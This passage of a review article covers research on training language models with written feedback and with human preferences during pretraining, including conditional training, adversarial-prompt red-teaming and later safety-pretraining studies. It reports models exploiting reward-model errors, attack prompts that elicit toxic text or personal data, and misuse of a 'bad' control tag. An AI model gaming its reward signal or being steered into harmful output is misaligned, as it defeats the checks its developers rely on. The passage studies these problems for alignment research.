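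This supports the intuition behind ILF, and Xu and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as an example of fine-tuning on feedback. But by the same measure, a full demonstration is better than feedback, because the learner needs only one. This weakens the case for ILF, since annotators took barely longer to write ideal summaries than comments. The theory also assumes a learner that keeps working on one problem without changing its parameters, whereas ILF has to improve a model's answers to new problems.

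Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, address ILF's need for new comments in every round. They use an expert's comments to train a reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning. They update the reward model with fresh comments, either at fixed intervals or when the model being trained starts to exploit the reward model's errors. FAR mistakenly described ILF as a way to learn a reward function, a description that fits this method much better.

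Ye and Benton tested it on short stories by Qwen3-8B and research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5, with stronger Claude models as the expert. For Haiku, fine-tuning the reward model on feedback matched training directly on the expert's scores, with a tenth of the expert judgments. For Qwen, it recovered about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer judgments. A reward model trained only on the expert's scores did much worse, and Qwen was exploiting its errors within 200 training steps. A reward model trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. This is better evidence for the value of comments than the ILF studies provide, because it compares comments with scores from the same expert. However, it comes from only two tasks, with one or two runs per method and no human experts. Ye and Benton cite the 2022 paper twice, once as evidence that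 comments carry more information than scores and once, alongside Constitutional AI, as an earlier way of turning language into training data.

Other researchers have used written feedback in different ways. *LETI*, by Wang, Peng and colleagues, trains code models on error messages, which are free to collect. *Text2Grad* links each phrase of a critique to the words it criticizes, so that training changes the model's behaviour on those words in particular. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) uses comments to guess what the user requires and tests each guess before relying on it. On a film recommendation task, the method succeeded 73% of the time within 20 attempts, compared with at most 42% for the prompting methods tested.

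### Do only the largest models learn from feedback?

The ILF developers had concluded from their word-removal test that only the largest GPT-3 models could use feedback. The code study already pointed to an exception. CodeGen-Mono, which has about 3% as many parameters as the largest GPT-3, was poor at following feedback from a prompt alone, but fine-tuning on 44 examples made it much better.

The later work fits this pattern. Luo and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B different comments to aim for, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark stayed between 76% and 78% whichever comment it was given. The version they had trained on feedback scored 68.5% when aiming for praise and 17.1% when aiming for harsh criticism. None of these studies repeated the word-removal test, and aiming for a comment is a different skill from revising a text. But models of 7 or 8 billion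 parameters can learn from written feedback when trained to, so the 2023 finding is best read as a finding about prompting GPT-3.

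## Does it help to use human preferences from the start of training?

ILF and RLHF both start with a model that imitates its pretraining text. Such a model tends to complete buggy code with more bugs, because buggy files usually continue that way. In a forum post about their 2023 paper, Korbak and colleagues pointed out that this problem can get worse as models improve, since a better predictor is also better at imitating bad text.

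Korbak and colleagues cited evidence that heavy filtering makes models less capable and can make them less robust. Instead of deleting the bad text, they wanted to keep it in the training data and add a signal that would stop the model from imitating it.

In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) credits Perez with the initial idea. Korbak designed the setup, ran most of the experiments and wrote the paper. The two authors who list FAR as an affiliation therefore did more of the work than the list of eight authors suggests.

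### Five ways to use a score

Each method starts with a score R for every segment of a document, where a segment is a sentence of prose or a line of code. Ordinary pretraining uses no such score and maximizes log π(x), the log-probability that the model π gives to the document x.

Filtering does the same but ignores documents with a low average score:

L(x) = log π(x) if the average of R(xⁱ) is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise

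The researchers repeat the remaining documents until the model has seen as many tokens as in ordinary pretraining.

Conditional training keeps every document and puts a tag cⁱ in front of each segment xⁱ. The tag is "good" if R(xⁱ) is at least t and "bad" otherwise:

L(x) = log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

The model learns to predict both kinds of text. When the researchers use it, they start with the "good" tag and set the probability of the "bad" tag to zero. Earlier researchers had used tags to control what a model writes, but Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each segment worked much better than tagging whole documents.

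Unlikelihood training maximizes log π for each token in a good segment and log(1 − π) for each token in a bad one, which makes tokens in bad segments less probable. Reward-weighted regression multiplies a segment's log-probability by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score, so low-scoring segments count for less. Advantage-weighted regression multiplies each token's log-probability by exp((R − V)/β), where V is the model's running prediction of R.

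Suppose a document reads, "The bus was late again. The driver is a worthless idiot. I got home at nine." The scorer gives the second sentence a 95% probability of being toxic, so R = −0.95. The other two sentences score close to 0 and pass the threshold. With β = 1, the value the researchers used for toxicity, the methods work as follows.

| Method | Effect on the example |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary pretraining | The model learns to imitate all three sentences. |
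| Filtering | The average score is too low, so the model never sees the document, including its two harmless sentences. |
| Conditional training | The model learns all three sentences, but with a "bad" tag before the insult. |
| Unlikelihood | The model learns the harmless sentences. Every word of the insult becomes less probable in its context, even "driver". |
| Reward-weighted regression | The insult counts for about 39% as much as a harmless sentence. |
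| Advantage-weighted regression | The first words of the insult count for less. Once V has fallen to about −0.95, the remaining words count almost fully. |

The last two rows suggest why the regression methods did poorly on toxicity. A toxicity probability can't exceed 1, so with β = 1 the weight in reward-weighted regression never falls below 0.37, and the model still learns a good deal from even the most toxic text.

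In the toxicity experiments, the threshold for conditional training was much stricter than the example implies. Only about the safest 5% of sentences got the "good" tag, so most of the "bad" sentences were probably harmless.

### The results

For each method and task, the researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the ideal amount for that size. The first task was to avoid offensive language, which they scored with Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. The second was to avoid personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and the third was to follow PEP8, the style guide for Python code. They scored these two with automatic checkers that counted pieces of personal information or PEP8 violations per character.

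The researchers calculated a misalignment score by sampling 4,096 short texts from a model without a prompt and averaging the texts' scores. On toxicity, the score was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, about 13 times lower. The score was still falling when training ended. Filtering came first or second on every task and beat conditional training on Python style. Unlikelihood training worked well only on toxicity, and the two regression methods were little better than ordinary pretraining.

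The researchers also measured how much general ability the models lost, mainly by their KL divergence from GPT-3. They assumed that a small model is more capable if its output distribution is closer to a strong model's. Conditional training offered the best trade-off between this measure and the misalignment score. Filtering reduced capability the most on the personal information and Python style tasks. The researchers acknowledged that the measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was.

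On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the toxicity model averaged 71.4 with conditional training and 72.1 with ordinary pretraining. For the personal-information models, the averages were 72.5 and 72.1, respectively. Conditional training was also slightly ahead at predicting the last word of a passage. It did worse than ordinary pretraining on HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write working Python functions. Filtering was the only method that matched ordinary pretraining on that test, which it did when each model had 100 attempts per problem. The claim in the paper's abstract that conditional training maintains performance on downstream tasks is fair for language but not for code.

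### Adversarial prompts

A model that behaves well without a prompt may still misbehave when someone provokes it. The researchers had InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3, write prompts meant to draw out bad text. They scored each prompt by the average misalignment score of the target model's responses, then showed InstructGPT four prompts, chosen mostly from the successful ones, and asked for more. They did this for ten rounds.

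On toxicity and personal information, the average score for conditional training after ten rounds was much lower than the score for ordinary pretraining after one. But scores for every PHF method kept rising with no clear plateau, so a more persistent attacker would presumably have raised them further.

The worst cases are less favourable to conditional training than the averages. On toxicity, the most effective prompt against the conditionally trained model scored 0.16, compared with 0.96 for ordinary pretraining. But on personal information, a list of e-mail addresses scored 0.058 against the conditionally trained model, while the most effective prompt against the ordinary model scored 0.036. The conditionally trained model also had the worse score on Python style, 0.71 compared with 0.41, but these figures are hard to interpret because the score covered the prompt as well as the response,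 and the most effective prompts themselves broke the style guide.

### Pretraining compared with fine-tuning

The paper's main claim is that using human preferences throughout pretraining works better than adding them afterwards. To test this, the researchers took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used the PHF methods for the remaining tokens, about 1.66 billion and 330 million respectively.

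On personal information, conditional training from the start reached a misalignment score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for fine-tuning on 1.66 billion tokens and 0.0023 for a shorter fine-tuning run. (The paper gives the shorter run as 3.3 billion tokens, but that is the length of the whole training, and the setup implies about 330 million.) The researchers called pretraining "two to three times more effective" than the shorter run, though these scores give a ratio of 1.8. The gap on toxicity was also large. Against adversarial prompts on personal information, the model trained with tags from the start took ten rounds to reach the score that a fine-tuned model had after one.

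Korbak and colleagues proposed the "Fresh Start Hypothesis" to explain this, which holds that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, but they said they had no strong evidence for it. The amount of feedback could also explain much of the gap, because the model that used tags from the start was trained on twice as many tagged tokens as one fine-tuned model and ten times as many as the other. Adding new tags to an existing model also made it temporarily worse for about the first 100 million tokens, which was nearly a third of the shorter fine-tuning run.

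On the other hand, both fine-tuning runs were long by the standards of the time. The researchers cited examples in which fine-tuning used between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget, so a typical fine-tuning run might have done even worse.

### How much the experiments can show

The models were tiny even for 2023, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters. The stand-ins for human preferences were also crude. Detoxify was trained on comments that people had rated, but the Python checker applies fixed rules, and the personal-information detector counts names of places and organizations, so a model could lower its score on that task by avoiding those names.

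The researchers used the same scorers to tag the training data and to evaluate the results. If Detoxify misses a certain kind of insult, sentences containing it can get the "good" tag in training, and the model's imitations of them will score well in the test. The experiments therefore show that pretraining can fit a model to a scorer, but they are weaker evidence about whether people would prefer the output.

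The paper lacks the most important comparison, between PHF and RLHF, so it gives no evidence that PHF is better. The researchers tried RLHF-style reinforcement learning but left it out because its results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. That could reflect poor tuning or the small models as easily as a weakness of the method. In their forum post, Korbak and colleagues conceded that PHF would probably need more data than RLHF to produce an assistant like ChatGPT, but they hoped PHF would reduce how much RLHF was necessary.

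The researchers also argued that conditional training might be safer than reinforcement learning in more capable systems, because it only teaches the model to imitate text that scores above a threshold, and the model doesn't generate its own training data. This argument is plausible, but the models in the experiments were too weak to test it.

### Reception

Korbak and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. On the forum, one reader objected that tagging a whole corpus and training from scratch seemed to take far more computation than fine-tuning, and suggested developing the reward model with fine-tuning first. Korbak and colleagues replied that a small, efficient reward model might need only a fraction of the computation of pretraining, and that developers could reuse the tags in many training runs. This is reasonable for large models,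 but in their own toxicity experiments the reward model was as big as the model they were training.

Another reader worried that anyone with access to the model could use the "bad" tag to make it behave badly. The models did tend to write toxic text when given that tag. The reader suggested deleting the tag from the model before release.

The best-known possible application is PaLM 2, a large language model that Google released in May 2023 and describes as having "built-in control over toxic generation". Korbak and colleagues cite it as "follow-up work" that got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data. If that is right, developers may not need to tag a whole corpus, which would lower the cost. But Google could easily have arrived at the idea independently, because PaLM 2 came out only three months after Korbak and colleagues' paper and control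 tokens were already a known technique.

### Larger models

Later researchers have trained models 14 to 56 times larger than the 2023 models. Their results mostly support keeping bad text in the training data, either labelled or rewritten, but give weaker support for using human preferences from the very start of training.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, then gave each model the same safety training. Nearly all of the models then refused harmful requests. The researchers next fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety but tends to weaken earlier safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

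| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Original web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6 |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0 |
| Full method, with tags on unsafe text | 8.4 |

Training on only the safest text made the model less safe, which fits Korbak and colleagues' argument against simple filtering. Maini and colleagues think a model that never sees unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Filtering is still used, however. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data before separate safety training.

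The tags in the full method are based on conditional training. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning tag at random places in unsafe text. When the model writes, a search procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. About 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the researchers introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when the tags were in pretraining. Some of this difference may come from the rewritten text and refusals, which would make it weaker support for the 2023 claim than it first appears. The researchers describe the model with the 30% rate as having had standard pretraining, and the 8% matches the result of the full method.

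Tags can be useful without expressing a preference. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers labelled pretraining documents with their source and repeated the 2023 toxicity test. Asking for text from Wikipedia lowered toxicity even in an ordinary model, and lowered it further in the model trained with source labels.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same methods as Maini and colleagues on models of the same size, but started them after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens. With ordinary sampling, the models were usually safest when the methods started at 20% or 60%. With the search procedure that avoids the warning tag, starting at 0% was best. The second result, which favours an early start, is more relevant here because conditional training also relies on tags when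 the model writes. However, the models with a later start had seen only safe text until then, so the study doesn't show whether a model can recover from early training on ordinary web text, which was the question in 2023.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to answering the question in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models of 6.9 billion parameters. They studied how training on text about AI affects a model's behaviour, using questions with one aligned and one misaligned answer. The ordinary model chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%. The advantage survived later safety training. When the researchers prompted the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model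 chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, using about a tenth as many. After safety training, this model chose the misaligned answer 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. Starting early therefore gained two percentage points at most, and a developer could get most of the benefit without retraining a model from scratch. This is evidence against the Fresh Start Hypothesis, at least for this kind of behaviour. However, picking between two written answers is an easier test than resisting an adversary. The 2023 models also had to unlearn writing habits, which may be harder to change late in training.

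Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, expanded the two tags of 2023 into 844 features describing the content of the upcoming text. Their model, Mancelle-3B, receives the features through a separate channel that the text can't alter. The team steered models towards a concept, then let an attacker try to remove the concept by adding text to the prompt. In one test, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 2 of 37 concepts with Mancelle-3B and 21 of 47 with Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary model of similar size that the researchers had fine-tuned to follow steering instructions. Early training may explain some of the difference, but so may the separate channel, which the 2023 models lacked. Most of the concepts were unrelated to safety.

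The amount of computation needed for tagging depends heavily on the labeller. Castillo and colleagues extracted the features with a model of 4 billion parameters, larger than the one they were training. Labelling took 5 to 10% of their computing budget, but only because they reused the same text nearly ten times. They estimate that without reuse it would have taken about half as much computation as pretraining. A small toxicity classifier would need far less computation, but it could only mark the kinds of bad text that somebody had thought of before training began.
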